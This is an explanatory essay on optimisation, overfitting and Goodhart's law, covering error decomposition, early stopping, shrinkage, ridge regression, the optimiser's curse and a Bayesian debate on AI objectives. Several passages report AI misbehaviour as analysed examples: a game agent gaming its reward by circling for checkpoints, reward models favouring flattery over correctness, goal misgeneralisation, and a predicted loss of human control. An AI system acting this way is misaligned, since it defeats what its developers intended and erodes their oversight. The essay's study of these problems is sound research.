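# Whether departing from an objective helps or harms generalisation in learned systems

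## Intended objective, estimated objective and learned system

In machine learning, developers choose a score and an optimisation procedure adjusts the system's parameters until the score is good, so developers do not write the rules themselves. They care about how the system will do on unseen cases, which researchers call *generalisation*. They cannot score the system on those cases, so they almost always score it on something else that they can measure.

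Up to a point, improving a system's score brings it closer to what its developers want. Past that point, further improvements often make the system worse on new cases, and several standard methods work by forgoing those improvements. Other departures from the score only make the system worse. The effect depends on whether a departure removes error already in the score or adds error of its own.

### Three things to compare

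Suppose developers want a classifier to tell whether a photograph contains an insect. They have 1,000 photographs, each labelled by a person.

The *intended objective* is what the developers want from the system across all the cases it will be used on. In this example, they want as few mistakes as possible on all the photographs that users will ever submit. Textbooks write this as an expected loss, where the loss is the penalty for one wrong answer and the expectation is its average over all possible cases, weighted by how often each occurs. The *estimated objective* is a measurable substitute, in this case the average loss on the 1,000 photographs. The *learned system* is whatever training produces, and it may not be the exact optimum of either objective.

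The intended objective, estimated objective and learned system can also be distinguished when the goal is harder to state. A company that wants a helpful chatbot has something like the true usefulness of the answers as its intended objective. Its estimated objective may be the score of a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. This estimate can be wrong in a way that more data will not fix. If people reliably prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, another 100,000 of their preferences will only make the estimate of that preference more precise. In the insect example, by contrast, another 100,000 correctly labelled photographs, drawn at random from what users submit, would bring the estimated objective very close to the intended one.

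"Departure" is therefore ambiguous unless we say which objective we mean. A classifier departs from the estimated objective when it does worse on the 1,000 photographs than it could have done, and from the intended objective when it does worse on future photographs than the best possible classifier would. It can move further from the estimated objective while getting closer to the intended one.

*Overfitting* occurs when a system's fit to the training data improves while its performance on new cases gets worse. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking the goal once people optimise it hard. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy.

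### Where the excess error comes from

Learning theory has a standard piece of bookkeeping for this. Consider four classifiers:

- B, the best classifier of any kind. Even B makes some mistakes, because some photographs are too blurred for anyone to tell.
- C, the best classifier that the chosen type of network can represent.
- S, the classifier of that type with the fewest mistakes on the 1,000 photographs.
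- T, the classifier that training actually returns.

Write R for the error rate on all future photographs. The excess error of T over B then splits into three:

R(T) − R(B) = (R(C) − R(B)) + (R(S) − R(C)) + (R(T) − R(S))

The first bracket is the *approximation error*, which comes from using a limited type of network. The second is the *estimation error*, which comes from choosing a network using only 1,000 photographs rather than all of them. In *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe the usual trade-off, in which a richer family of functions lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error. Learning therefore underfits if the family is too small and overfits if it is too large. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), Bottou and Bousquet added the third bracket, the *optimisation error*, which arises when training does not reach S.

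Brown and Ali (2024) show in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* that bias and variance do not correspond to approximation and estimation error, although many textbooks treat them as equivalent. Bias and variance describe how a training method behaves on average over all the training sets it might have received. Bias includes part of the estimation error, and variance includes the rest along with the optimisation error.

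Some invented numbers make the split concrete.

| Classifier | Mistakes on the 1,000 photographs | Mistakes on all future photographs |
|---|---|---|
| B, best of any kind | 2% | 2% |
| C, best of the chosen type | 4% | 4% |
| S, best fit to the sample | 0% | 12% |
| T, training stopped early | 5% | 9% |

T's excess error is 9 − 2 = 7 percentage points. Approximation contributes 2 points, estimation 8, and optimisation 9 − 12 = −3. Stopping early raised the error on the sample by 5 points but lowered it by 3 on the photographs that matter.

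This could happen if 20 of the 1,000 photographs were so blurred that their labels were guesses. S matches all 20 guesses. To match them, the network has to adjust its rule to fit those images, and it then mislabels new photographs that resemble them. Training tends to fit broad patterns early and unusual individual cases late, so stopping early can keep most of the broad patterns while leaving many of the unusual cases unfitted.

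Bottou and Bousquet argue for stopping short for a different reason, which is to save computing time. Because the sample is only an approximation, they see little point in minimising the error on it to many decimal places. For simple linear models with d parameters and n examples, they bound the sum of the estimation and optimisation errors by a constant times ρ + √(d/n), where ρ is how far above the sample optimum training may stop. With 10 parameters, 1,000 examples and ρ = 0.01, the bound is 0.11, ignoring the constant. Making the optimisation a hundred times more accurate reduces it to 0.1001, while using 4,000 examples at the original accuracy reduces it to 0.06. When computing time is fixed, it is therefore better to use it on more examples than on more accurate optimisation.

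That bound, though, only increases with ρ. Because it is an upper bound on the error, it cannot show that stopping optimisation early reduces the error.

### An error term that can be negative

Optimisation error can be negative, as the −3 in the example shows. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses the same three-part split and evaluates every term on the whole population of cases, but mistakenly marks all three as nonnegative. Approximation and estimation error cannot be negative, because B has the lowest R of all classifiers and C has the lowest R within its type. But S is guaranteed to have the lowest error only on the sample, so T can have a lower error than S on the population. Rosenberg (2018), in lecture slides for a machine-learning course at New York University, also says that optimisation error can be negative, and adds that the corresponding gap on the sample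 cannot be.

The nonnegative label would be right for a version of the split that measures the optimisation term on the sample. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) uses this version and adds a separate term for generalisation error, but the sum is only an upper bound on the excess error. *Generalization Error Bounds for Optimization Algorithms via Stability* (2016) calls the gap in expected risk "optimization error" and the quantity optimisation theorists usually study "convergence error".

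Maier and colleagues use the split to attack the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption*, the belief that training returns a system which is optimal for the specified objective over the whole population. They argue that a single nonzero term makes the assumption false. With the sign corrected, that inference fails, because an estimation error of 8 and an optimisation error of −8 would cancel. Exact cancellation is unlikely, so their conclusion that trained systems almost never satisfy the assumption still holds. However, the three terms can't be read as three separate departures from what the developers wanted, because one of them can offset the others.

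It can push back only so far. T is itself a classifier of the chosen type, so it cannot beat C, and the second and third brackets together cannot fall below zero. At best, stopping short pays back the estimation error in full. It has nothing to offer when the estimation error is already close to zero, as it would be with a vast and representative sample. (Averaging several classifiers can produce one outside the chosen type, and Brown and Ali give an example in which the average does better than any single member. For averages this limit does not hold.)

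The gain can still be very large. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that outputs a probability for each of two labels. The labels are noisy, so the true probability is rarely close to 0 or 1. The model has at least as many effective parameters as training examples (2,000 against 1,000 in the simulation), so some setting of the parameters classifies every training example correctly. Once training finds such a setting, it can always lower the training loss a little further by scaling up all the parameters, which drives the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1. Some of these near-certain predictions are wrong on new cases, and the loss on a wrong prediction grows without limit as the prediction approaches certainty.

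Wu and colleagues prove that the excess loss on new cases goes to infinity if training runs to convergence, but goes to zero as the sample grows if training stops at the right moment. Scaling the parameters changes the model's confidence but not which label it favours, so a higher loss need not mean more wrong labels. But for a broad class of these problems, any model that fits the data perfectly needs exponentially many examples to get the number of wrong labels near its minimum, while the stopped model needs only polynomially many.

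Their theorem defines the stopping point using the true parameters, which no developer knows, so it shows that a good stopping point exists but not how to find it. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) derives the expected excess error after each training step for a simpler model, and gives conditions under which stopping early does and does not help.

### Deliberate departures, accidental ones, and what a test can detect

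Developers often miss the optimum of the estimate on purpose. *Regularisation* is the general name for any deliberate change to training that keeps the system from the exact optimum of the fit to the data, and early stopping is one kind. Other misses are accidental, as when the computing budget runs out or the procedure settles on a mediocre solution. Whether a departure helps does not depend on intent, since the split contains no term for it. A run that crashed at the moment the developer chose to stop would have returned the same T. A developer who deliberately stops far too early gets a classifier that has barely learned to recognise insects.

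Some departures are hard to place on either side. Stochastic gradient descent updates the parameters from one randomly chosen example at a time, so each update takes little computation but is imprecise. Bottou and Bousquet compared four training algorithms under a fixed time limit and found that the stochastic ones optimised worst but performed best on new cases. The imprecision was a side effect of using less computation per update, which let the algorithms process more examples in the time allowed. In their setting, the extra examples improved performance more than the imprecision reduced it.

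The kind of test developers use to check whether a departure helped determines which errors they can detect. In an *in-distribution* test, the new cases come from the same source as the training data. The developers might set aside 200 more photographs from the same collection and count mistakes on those. This catches S in the example above, because a classifier that adjusted its rule to fit 20 blurred images does badly on new images.

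An *out-of-distribution* test uses cases from a different source or different conditions. Maier and colleagues cite a vision model that learned to associate leafy backgrounds with insects and could fail when insects appeared in unusual places. Suppose the insect classifier has the same fault and a user submits a photograph of a cockroach on a kitchen floor. The 200 extra photographs would not reveal the fault, since nearly all the insects in them also sit on leaves. Using those photographs to decide when to stop training would not help either, because they accurately measure the error on the photographer's collection, while the intended objective was the error on what users submit.

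This also exposes a difference in how people use the phrase "estimation error". Bottou and Bousquet assume that the training examples are independent draws from the very distribution on which the system will be judged, so their estimation error is the luck of the draw and it shrinks as the sample grows. Maier and colleagues define the population as the situations a system meets after deployment. Their estimation error therefore includes the missing kitchen floors, and a million more photographs of insects on leaves would not reduce that part. (A worse possibility is a system that stays fully competent in new conditions and pursues a different goal there, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.)

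### Two positions on holding optimisation back

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2022 that overfitting is one case of a much more general problem. Developers want accuracy on new data, which they cannot optimise directly, so they optimise a proxy. Performance on the proxy and the goal improves together at first because the two are similar. Once training has exhausted that similarity, performance on the goal often gets worse in absolute terms, sometimes without limit, while performance on the proxy keeps improving. He calls this the strong version of Goodhart's law, which says that optimising a measure effectively enough makes the thing it was meant to measure deteriorate. He sees the same pattern in schools that teach to the test and in pay schemes that reward scientists per publication, though he concedes that such examples may be facile.

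Most of his remedies, which come from machine learning, limit optimisation. They include penalties on extreme parameter values, injected noise, smaller models and early stopping, which he considers the most effective protection against catastrophic overfitting. But making a model much larger can also cure overfitting. He fitted three models to the same ten data points. The model with 4 parameters could not fit the points exactly, but its curve passed smoothly near them. The model with 10 had just enough parameters to fit them all, but its curve swung wildly between them. The model with 10,000 fitted them all and its curve stayed smooth. This result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that less optimisation is safer.

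Maier and colleagues argue that trained systems never quite satisfy their objective and that the objective never quite captures what its developers meant, so there is always some discrepancy between intention and behaviour. In the mathematical results they draw on, whether hard optimisation then does harm depends on how often the discrepancy takes extreme values compared with the true goal. Developers cannot measure this for a goal they cannot write down. Maier and colleagues consider serious failure a plausible default for general-purpose AI, expect it to end in loss of human control as systems become more autonomous, and call for a principled limit on optimisation. Their argument is weakest in calling failure a plausible default. The results they rely on hold for particular families of probability distributions, as they acknowledge, and their view that real systems are among the harmful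 cases is a judgement.

They suggest stopping training early as one way to impose the limit, although they had earlier listed it as a source of deviation from the objective. The two positions are consistent if the two kinds of departure are kept separate. Stopping early moves the system away from the optimum of the estimate, and they recommend it because they distrust the estimate. Sohl-Dickstein agrees with them on this but not on capacity. He counts bigger models among the remedies, while they propose restricting what a model can represent.

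Some people deny that overfitting and Goodhart's law are the same thing. In their view Goodhart's law is broader, and its standard examples include adversaries who set out to break the measure. A school can rearrange its timetable around an exam, for example, but photographs do not change in response to a classifier. Goodhart's law can also apply without sampling error. Maier and colleagues retell the case of an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled endlessly to collect checkpoint rewards and never finished the race. The score was exactly what the programmers had specified, but it was the wrong score, so more data about it would not have helped.

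The dispute matters in practice because Sohl-Dickstein's favourite remedy is to stop training when performance on the goal starts to worsen, which requires developers to detect that point. The insect classifier's developers can do so easily by watching for a rise in error on the 200 extra photographs, because those photographs carry labels of the same kind as the goal. A chatbot's developers have no comparable set of answers labelled with their true usefulness. They have only more human ratings, which may share the fault they are trying to detect.

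## Shrinkage, penalties and early stopping

The simplest way to depart from an estimate is to report a smaller number than the one measured, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. This can bring the estimate closer to the truth even when the measurement's only error is random.

### One noisy number

Suppose a quantity has true value θ, and a measurement X equals θ plus random noise that averages zero and has variance σ². A statistician reports cX instead of X, with c between 0 and 1. The report misses the truth by c times the noise minus (1 − c)θ. Squaring this and averaging over the noise removes the cross term and leaves

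expected squared error = c²σ² + (1 − c)²θ²

The first term is the error from the noise that remains after shrinkage, and the second is the error from shrinking the signal. Reporting X unchanged (c = 1) gives an error of σ².

With σ² = 4 and c = 0.5, the error at θ = 2 is 1 + 1 = 2, half the raw measurement's error of 4. At θ = 4, the error is 1 + 4 = 5, so halving the measurement makes the estimate worse. Only the size of the signal differs between the two cases. Halving breaks even at θ² = 3σ², where θ is about 3.5 in this example.

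Milder shrinkage would have helped in both cases. As c drops just below 1, the noise term falls immediately, while the lost signal grows with (1 − c)² and is negligible at first. So some shrinkage beats none for any θ. The best c is θ²/(θ² + σ²), which is 0.5 for θ = 2 and 0.8 for θ = 4, but calculating it requires θ, the unknown quantity being estimated.

### Several numbers at once

Measurements of several quantities together show roughly how large the signal is. If p quantities are each measured with noise of variance 1, the squared measurements add up, on average, to p plus the sum of the squared true values. A total near p therefore suggests that most of what was measured is noise, and the signal is likely to be stronger the further the total is above p.

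Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, showed that the raw measurements are not the best available estimates once p is at least three. In 1961, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit replacement, which multiplies every measurement by

c = 1 − (p − 2)/(X₁² + … + Xₚ²)

For p quantities, the expected total squared error of the raw measurements is p. The James–Stein error is 2 when all the true values are zero and rises towards p as they grow, without ever reaching it. For ten quantities, the James–Stein error is therefore at least 2 and always below 10, the error of the raw measurements. This holds even if the quantities are unrelated.

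The result applies to total squared error and assumes independent, normally distributed noise with known, equal variance. James and Stein extended it to unknown variance. They also stated a version that doesn't assume normality, but had no formula for it that they could seriously recommend. With only one or two quantities, no estimator beats the raw measurements whatever the true values are.

Because the guarantee covers the total, individual estimates can get worse. A textbook chapter, *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, uses the batting averages (hits per attempt) of 18 baseball players in 1970, in partly artificial data. The task is to predict each player's average over the rest of the season from his first 90 attempts. Shrinking each early average about two-thirds of the way towards the group's average of 0.254 cut the total squared error from 0.0425 to 0.0218. (Shrinking towards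 a group average instead of zero requires at least four quantities.)

Roberto Clemente was one of the 18. He hit 0.333 early on, the formula lowered his estimate to 0.279, and he went on to hit 0.346. Across 1,000 simulations of the early season, shrinkage made the estimates worse for four players, the two best hitters and the two worst. Clemente's typical error rose from 0.049 to 0.077, and all 1,000 of his shrunken estimates were too low. Capping how far shrinkage could move any one player's estimate reduced his error to 0.056 and kept most of the overall gain. According to the chapter, a baseball fan would have known not to pool Clemente with 17 ordinary hitters.

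### Ridge regression

A trained model has many parameters, and the data usually constrain some of them much better than others. Linear regression, for example, predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. If two inputs are near-duplicates, the data constrain the sum of their weights well but the difference very little. The least-squares fit, which minimises the squared error on the sample, can then give one input a huge positive weight and the other a huge negative one.

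*Ridge regression* discourages this by minimising the average squared error on the n examples plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, where the developer chooses λ. Let s be the variance of the inputs along one of the directions in which they vary independently. The least-squares estimate in that direction has noise of variance σ²/(ns), where σ² is now the variance of the noise in a single outcome, so the noise is greatest where the inputs vary least. Ridge multiplies the estimate by s/(s + λ). This factor is the c of the one-number case, but with a different value in each direction.

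Hoerl and Kennard proved in *Ridge Regression* (1970) that some positive λ always gives weights with a smaller expected squared distance from the true ones than least squares does. As with c, when λ rises from zero, the error from noise falls immediately, while the error from lost signal starts at zero and at first barely grows. Any positive λ below σ²/n divided by the square of the largest true weight (measured along those directions) works. The theorem assumes that the linear model is correct, no input is an exact linear combination of the others, and the noise is uncorrelated across examples and has the same variance for each.

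It proves that a good λ exists, but the bound depends on the unknown weights. Hoerl and Kennard thought a better estimate than least squares "not difficult" to select in practice. The textbook chapter is less confident: unlike the James–Stein formula, ridge comes with no guarantee for a λ picked from the data, and there is "no foolproof way" to pick one. Jensen and Ramirez (2008), in *Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression*, complain of errors in the method's theory and use that have persisted since the 1970 paper. (Hoerl and Kennard also mention that a ridge estimate is the posterior mean under a prior centred on zero, which is the Bayesian reading of shrinkage.)

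A penalty can improve a model's weights without much improving its predictions. The chapter fits a model that predicts the progress of diabetes in 442 patients from ten inputs. With a penalty of 0.1, the weight on total cholesterol went from −792 to −84, and the weight on LDL cholesterol went from +477 to −71. The two large weights had mostly been offsetting each other. The estimated standard error of the total cholesterol weight fell from 416 to 44, but by the chapter's estimate the accuracy of the predictions hardly changed, because the lost signal nearly cancelled the reduction in noise.

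### The optimiser's curse

Shrinkage also corrects a bias that appears whenever someone picks the option with the best estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is right on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their simplest example, in which three options each have a true value of zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten options, the highest averages 1.54.

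The proof compares the winner with the truly best option. The winner's estimate is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. Since the truly best option's overestimate averages zero, the winner's averages at least zero.

The winner's curse weakens when the options really differ, because the best one then tends to be chosen. It weakens more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported, though. Their 2006 paper gave an average disappointment of 0.22 for true values of −1, 0 and 1, but that figure came from a simulation error, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it to 0.54. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) offers a correction for the curse that fades away as the winner's lead over the other candidates grows.

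If 100 options have true values drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each estimate adds independent standard normal noise, the estimates have variance 2. The highest of 100 normal draws averages about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate averages 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55. Half the variance in the estimates comes from the true values, so the true value of the option with the highest estimate averages half that, about 1.77. Multiplying its estimate by c = 0.5 removes the bias.

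But halving all 100 estimates leaves their order unchanged, so the same option is still chosen. The truly best of the 100 options averages 2.51, about 0.74 more than the chosen one, and shrinkage does not reduce this gap.

Shrinkage changes the choice only when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose option A has an estimate of 3.0 with noise variance 3, and option B has an estimate of 1.5 with noise variance 0.5. If true values vary around zero with variance 1, the shrunken estimates are 0.75 for A and 1.0 for B, so B ranks first. *SAGE* (2026) applies this kind of correction to a system that searches for better language model prompts, discounting each winning prompt's measured gain according to how noisy the measurement was. In its deployment data, the noise was larger than the real spread between gains, so the discounts were substantial.

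Correcting the winner's estimate and picking a better winner are thus different aims, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's aim. Both need some idea of how true values are distributed, and Ben-Haim asks where that would come from. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on large-scale online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that such corrections are sensitive to the assumed distribution, arguably more so after selection. They add shrinkage factors specific to each experiment to reduce that sensitivity.

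Training a classifier also selects the best-scoring option from an enormous number of parameter settings. In the insect example, the classifier S made no mistakes on the 1,000 photographs but misclassified 12% of future ones. This 12-point gap is the optimiser's disappointment. Knowing that S's score was too high does not improve S. A better classifier requires training that discounts the unreliable parts of the fit more heavily than the reliable parts, as ridge regression does by shrinking the noisy directions most.

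### Early stopping as a penalty

Early stopping does much the same without an explicit penalty. Suppose gradient descent on a linear regression starts with every weight at zero and repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the error on the sample. The weights change quickly along directions in which the inputs vary a lot and slowly along directions in which the inputs barely vary. The estimates are noisiest along the slow directions, so training that stops early has mostly fitted the reliable part.

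Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, analysed this for gradient descent with infinitely small steps. By time t, training has covered a fraction 1 − exp(−ts) of the distance to the least-squares estimate in a direction with variance s. Ridge keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of that estimate. The two fractions behave similarly when λ = 1/t, so longer training corresponds to a weaker penalty. In each direction, the expected error of the stopped weights is again c²σ² + (1 − c)²θ², with σ² replaced by the direction's own noise, σ²/(ns).

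The following invented example has three directions, a true weight of 1 in each, and σ²/n = 0.1. Ridge uses λ = 0.1, and gradient descent stops at t = 10.

| Variance s of the inputs | Fraction kept by ridge | Fraction kept by stopping | Error of full fit | Error of ridge | Error of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
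| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Total | | | 11.10 | 1.50 | 1.54 |

Nearly all of the reduction in weight error comes from the last direction, where both methods barely use the data. Predictions on similar cases improve less, because those cases also vary little along that direction. Multiplying each weight error by s gives a prediction error of 0.30 for the full fit and 0.16 for the stopped one.

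Ali and colleagues proved that stopping training at time t gives weights whose error is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t. When both methods use their best settings and the error is averaged over true weights with no preferred direction, the factor is at most 1.22. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the errors at the two best settings differed by less than half a percent.

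Researchers have since disagreed about whether an explicit penalty or early stopping is better. Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, favour the penalty. Without one, the error on new cases falls and then rises during training, but with the best penalty it only falls, so there is no reason to stop early. They also prove that, except in trivial cases, early stopping alone never quite matches the best ridge estimate. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, favour early stopping. They find that the error of early-stopped gradient descent stays within a constant factor of ridge's across all linear regression problems in which the model is correct (and some technical conditions hold), while on some of these problems ridge is far worse however well its penalty is tuned.

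The two results are consistent because they rest on different assumptions. Stark and Steinberger assume that the signal is spread evenly over all directions, in which case ridge with the right λ applies the best possible c in each. Wu and colleagues also allow the signal to be mainly in the strong directions. If the true weight in the first row of the table were 10 instead of 1, ridge would keep only 91% of it, and its error in that direction would rise to 0.91. The stopped weights would keep almost all of it, and their error would stay at 0.10.

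*Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) links early stopping to explicit penalties for a wider family of training methods, but its bounds are coarser. In a deep network the directions shift during training, so the table applies only as an analogy.

### What held-out data contribute

Under the even-spread assumption, the best λ is the noise variance times the number of weights, divided by the product of the number of examples and the sum of the squared true weights. Developers know how many weights and examples they have but rarely know the noise variance or the sum of the squared true weights, so they can use held-out data to choose λ instead.

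The insect classifier's developers can train with several penalties, or save the network at several points during one run, then score each version on the 200 extra photographs and keep the best. Those 200 played no part in the fitting, so for any network fixed beforehand the held-out score is right on average. (If the training labels themselves are flawed, stopping early can also keep a network from learning the flaws.)

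The optimiser's curse also applies here, because the developers are again choosing the best of several noisy scores. On 200 photographs, a classifier with a true error rate of 9% will usually score within about 2 points of that. If the scores of ten equally good classifiers varied independently, the best would appear to have an error rate of about 6%. Snapshots from a single training run mostly misclassify the same photographs, so their scores vary together and the bias is smaller. Mudd and colleagues attribute the problem to using the same experiments both to select and to evaluate. The usual remedy is a third set of data, kept only for the final score.

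Holding data out also leaves fewer examples to train on. Cross-validation reduces this problem by splitting the data into parts and holding out each in turn, but it needs a training run for each part. Stark and Steinberger consider that this often takes too much computation for exact ridge regression on very large data sets, so they estimate the noise and the signal directly from the training data instead.

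### When a penalty removes more signal than noise

In any one direction, a penalty helps only if it removes more noise than signal. The true weight in the table's last row could be 10 instead of 1, for example if a feature hardly varies in the sample but matters a great deal when it does. The full fit would still have an error of 10 in that direction, but the stopped fit would have an error of about 82, because stopping removes nine-tenths of the weight. Stopping does harm there whenever the true weight exceeds about 3.5. Developers would see the damage on held-out data and train longer, but longer training also lets in the noise from every other weak direction. In some very large models, the best penalty is zero or even negative.

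More data can have the same effect. If the true weight is again 1 in every direction and the model gets 100 times as many examples, the total error of the full fit drops from 11.10 to 0.11. Stopping at t = 10 still discards the same share of the signal, which leaves an error of 0.96. That is almost nine times the error of the full fit, whereas with the original amount of data, stopping there cut the error to a seventh.

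## The Bayesian account: averaging over hypotheses

Ridge regression and early stopping fit the sample less closely than possible, and how closely they should fit it depends on how large the true values are. Bayesian statisticians include what they know about the size of these values in the objective. In their view, a system should then fully optimise that objective, because any departure from it can only add error.

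### Posterior expected loss

A Bayesian starts with a set of hypotheses and a *prior*, which gives each hypothesis a weight before the data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. The new weights are the *posterior*. The *posterior expected loss* of a decision is its average loss across the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior. The Bayesian picks the decision with the lowest posterior expected loss.

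If the true hypothesis is a random draw from the prior and the data come from that hypothesis, no method of turning data into decisions has a lower average loss than the Bayesian one. Any method's average loss is its posterior expected loss averaged over all possible data sets, and the Bayesian method minimises posterior expected loss for each data set.

Shrinkage follows from this rule. Let the true values vary around zero with variance τ², and let a measurement x add noise with variance σ², both normally distributed. The posterior weight of a value θ is proportional to

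exp(−θ²/2τ²) × exp(−(x − θ)²/2σ²)

The first factor comes from the prior and the second from the measurement. Collecting the terms in θ gives another normal curve, whose mean is

m = x × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

If that curve has variance v, the expected squared error of reporting a number a is v + (a − m)², so the best report is m. Here m is the raw measurement times the ideal shrinkage factor for a single quantity, with the unknown θ² replaced by τ², its average under the prior.

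If τ² = 1, an option with an estimate of 4 and a noise variance of 9 has a posterior expected value of 4 × 1/10 = 0.4. One with an estimate of 3 and a noise variance of 1 has a posterior expected value of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, so the Bayesian chooses it despite its lower estimate. She departs from the raw estimates but still maximises posterior expected value.

She also escapes the optimiser's curse, the tendency of the best-looking option to turn out worse than it looked. *AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, explains why. An option's posterior mean is its average true value given the data, and the data also determine which option she chooses, so on average the chosen option is worth its posterior mean.

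The team also worked through a case in which some options have much larger errors than others and the agent cannot tell which. The very highest scores then come mostly from large errors, so the expected true value of the options with those scores falls back towards the prior mean, and options with more moderate scores are the better choice. A Bayesian who knew how the errors were distributed would pass over the top scorers without needing a separate rule for caution.

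All of this works only if she has the right variances. If she believed the first option's noise variance was 1 instead of 9, she would value it at 2.0, choose it, and get only 0.4 on average.

### The average and the most probable hypothesis

Averaging over hypotheses can give a different answer from acting on the most probable one. Suppose the posterior gives 40% to a hypothesis under which a new photograph shows an insect, and 30% to each of two others under which it does not. Acting on the most probable hypothesis means answering "insect", with a 60% chance of being wrong. Averaging over all three means answering "no insect", which lowers that chance to 40%.

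A normal curve has its peak at its mean, so ridge regression can count as either method. The posterior of a neural network is much more irregular, and its highest point may be a narrow spike that holds little of the total weight. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) point out in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that ordinary network training with a suitable penalty searches for that peak. Bayesian deep learning instead samples many networks, each with a probability proportional to its posterior weight, and averages their predictions. Theory for simpler models suggested that this should work better, as did the success of averaging separately trained networks.

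### Demski and Armstrong on Goodhart's law

The same reasoning might protect a system whose designers cannot state its goal exactly. Stuart Armstrong's *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019) proposes giving an AI system the designers' best guess at a *utility function* (a score for how good each outcome is) and an account of how wrong that guess might be.

Armstrong's example is a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag. It loses 1 point per turn and 100 points for running over a baby. With only those rules, the robot steers round the baby but smashes some vases, which the designers also valued but had not mentioned. Armstrong would instead tell it that people value about one in six types of object, at 10 points each. Running over any unknown object then carries an expected penalty of about 1.7 points. The best route takes nine turns and runs over two objects,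 for an expected score of about −12.3. A robot that acted on the most probable hypothesis about each object would treat them all as worthless.

Designers may underestimate their own uncertainty. In Armstrong's story, they first say that one object in twelve matters, then one in nine, then one in six, though on reflection they would say one in three. The robot infers one in three from the pattern of their corrections. Armstrong argued that no Goodhart problem would remain if designers could account for all their uncertainty in this way, but he allowed that some human uncertainty might be missing from the system's model.

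Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, had once made a similar claim but withdrew it in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He questioned why it should be safe to optimise an average of several roughly correct utility functions if it is unsafe to optimise one of them very hard, since the average is also only roughly correct. The average may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but he saw no reason to expect a difference in kind.

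Part of Demski's case concerns *calibration*. A learner is calibrated if its estimates are right on average at every level; the options it values at 0.8, for instance, average 0.8 in true value. Bayesian updating guarantees this only if the prior is right or, with enough data, if one of the hypotheses is true. Otherwise a Bayesian learner can repeatedly see its estimates come out too high and still not fully correct them. Demski imagines a system that values some options above 0.99 when they are worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would lower those estimates, and its top choices might then be options valued at 0.989. But it learns such corrections from experience, so calibration gives little protection at extreme values it has rarely encountered.

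*Realizability* is the assumption that one of the hypotheses is true. Demski considers it unrealistic for a system that is a small part of the world it models, since the world is more complicated than any set of hypotheses the system could hold. Without realizability, beliefs may keep oscillating as evidence arrives. He is also unsure whether people have a single true utility function that the set could contain.

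Hard optimisation of the average can select an option that scores badly on the true utility function, even if that function is in the set. Suppose there are five candidates with equal weight. One option scores −3 on the true candidate and +1 on each of the other four, while another scores 0 on all five. The system chooses the first because its average is (4 − 3)/5 = 0.2. With a weight of 0.2 on the true candidate, the system will accept a loss of up to 4 points on that candidate for a gain of one point on each of the others. If each utility runs from 0 to 1, the true candidate needs a weight above one half to guarantee that the system will not drive its utility to zero.

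Such lopsided options might be rare, because every candidate with much weight has to agree with the same human feedback. Demski grants that this helps. But the candidates agree mostly about familiar plans, and a powerful optimiser also searches unfamiliar ones, where they differ more. The plan with the highest average rating may well be a strange one that most candidates rate extremely highly and one rates as terrible.

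Armstrong agreed in the comments that realizability is necessary. But he defines the desired utility function as the output of a specified procedure for building it from human preferences, so the correct answer is in the set by definition, provided the set is large enough. He added that the system doesn't need to foresee every problem, as long as it would recognise one when it met it. He also thought the one-half threshold was too pessimistic, because it assumes that the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If the true candidate assigns −30 instead of −3 to losing something essential, the average of the first option is (4 − 30)/5 = −5.2, and the system rejects it.

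Demski accepted that further assumptions could make averaging work, but he preferred assumptions about how the system learns its candidates to ones about resources. Another commenter suggested that the system would ask its overseers whenever plausible candidates differed on a plan. Demski answered that asking questions has downsides and eventually stops being informative, and that the system would then optimise whatever mixture of candidates was left.

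He also suggested that the utilities could be multiplied together instead of averaged, with each raised to the power of its weight. If any candidate's utility is zero, the product is then zero, however high the others are. He suspected that this method had problems of its own. One is that the designers would have to know where each utility's zero lies, because moving it can change the choice. Adding 4 to every score in the five-candidate example makes them all positive, and the product is then 4.0 for the safe option and about 3.6 for the lopsided one. Adding 10 instead gives 10.0 and about 10.05, which reverses the choice.

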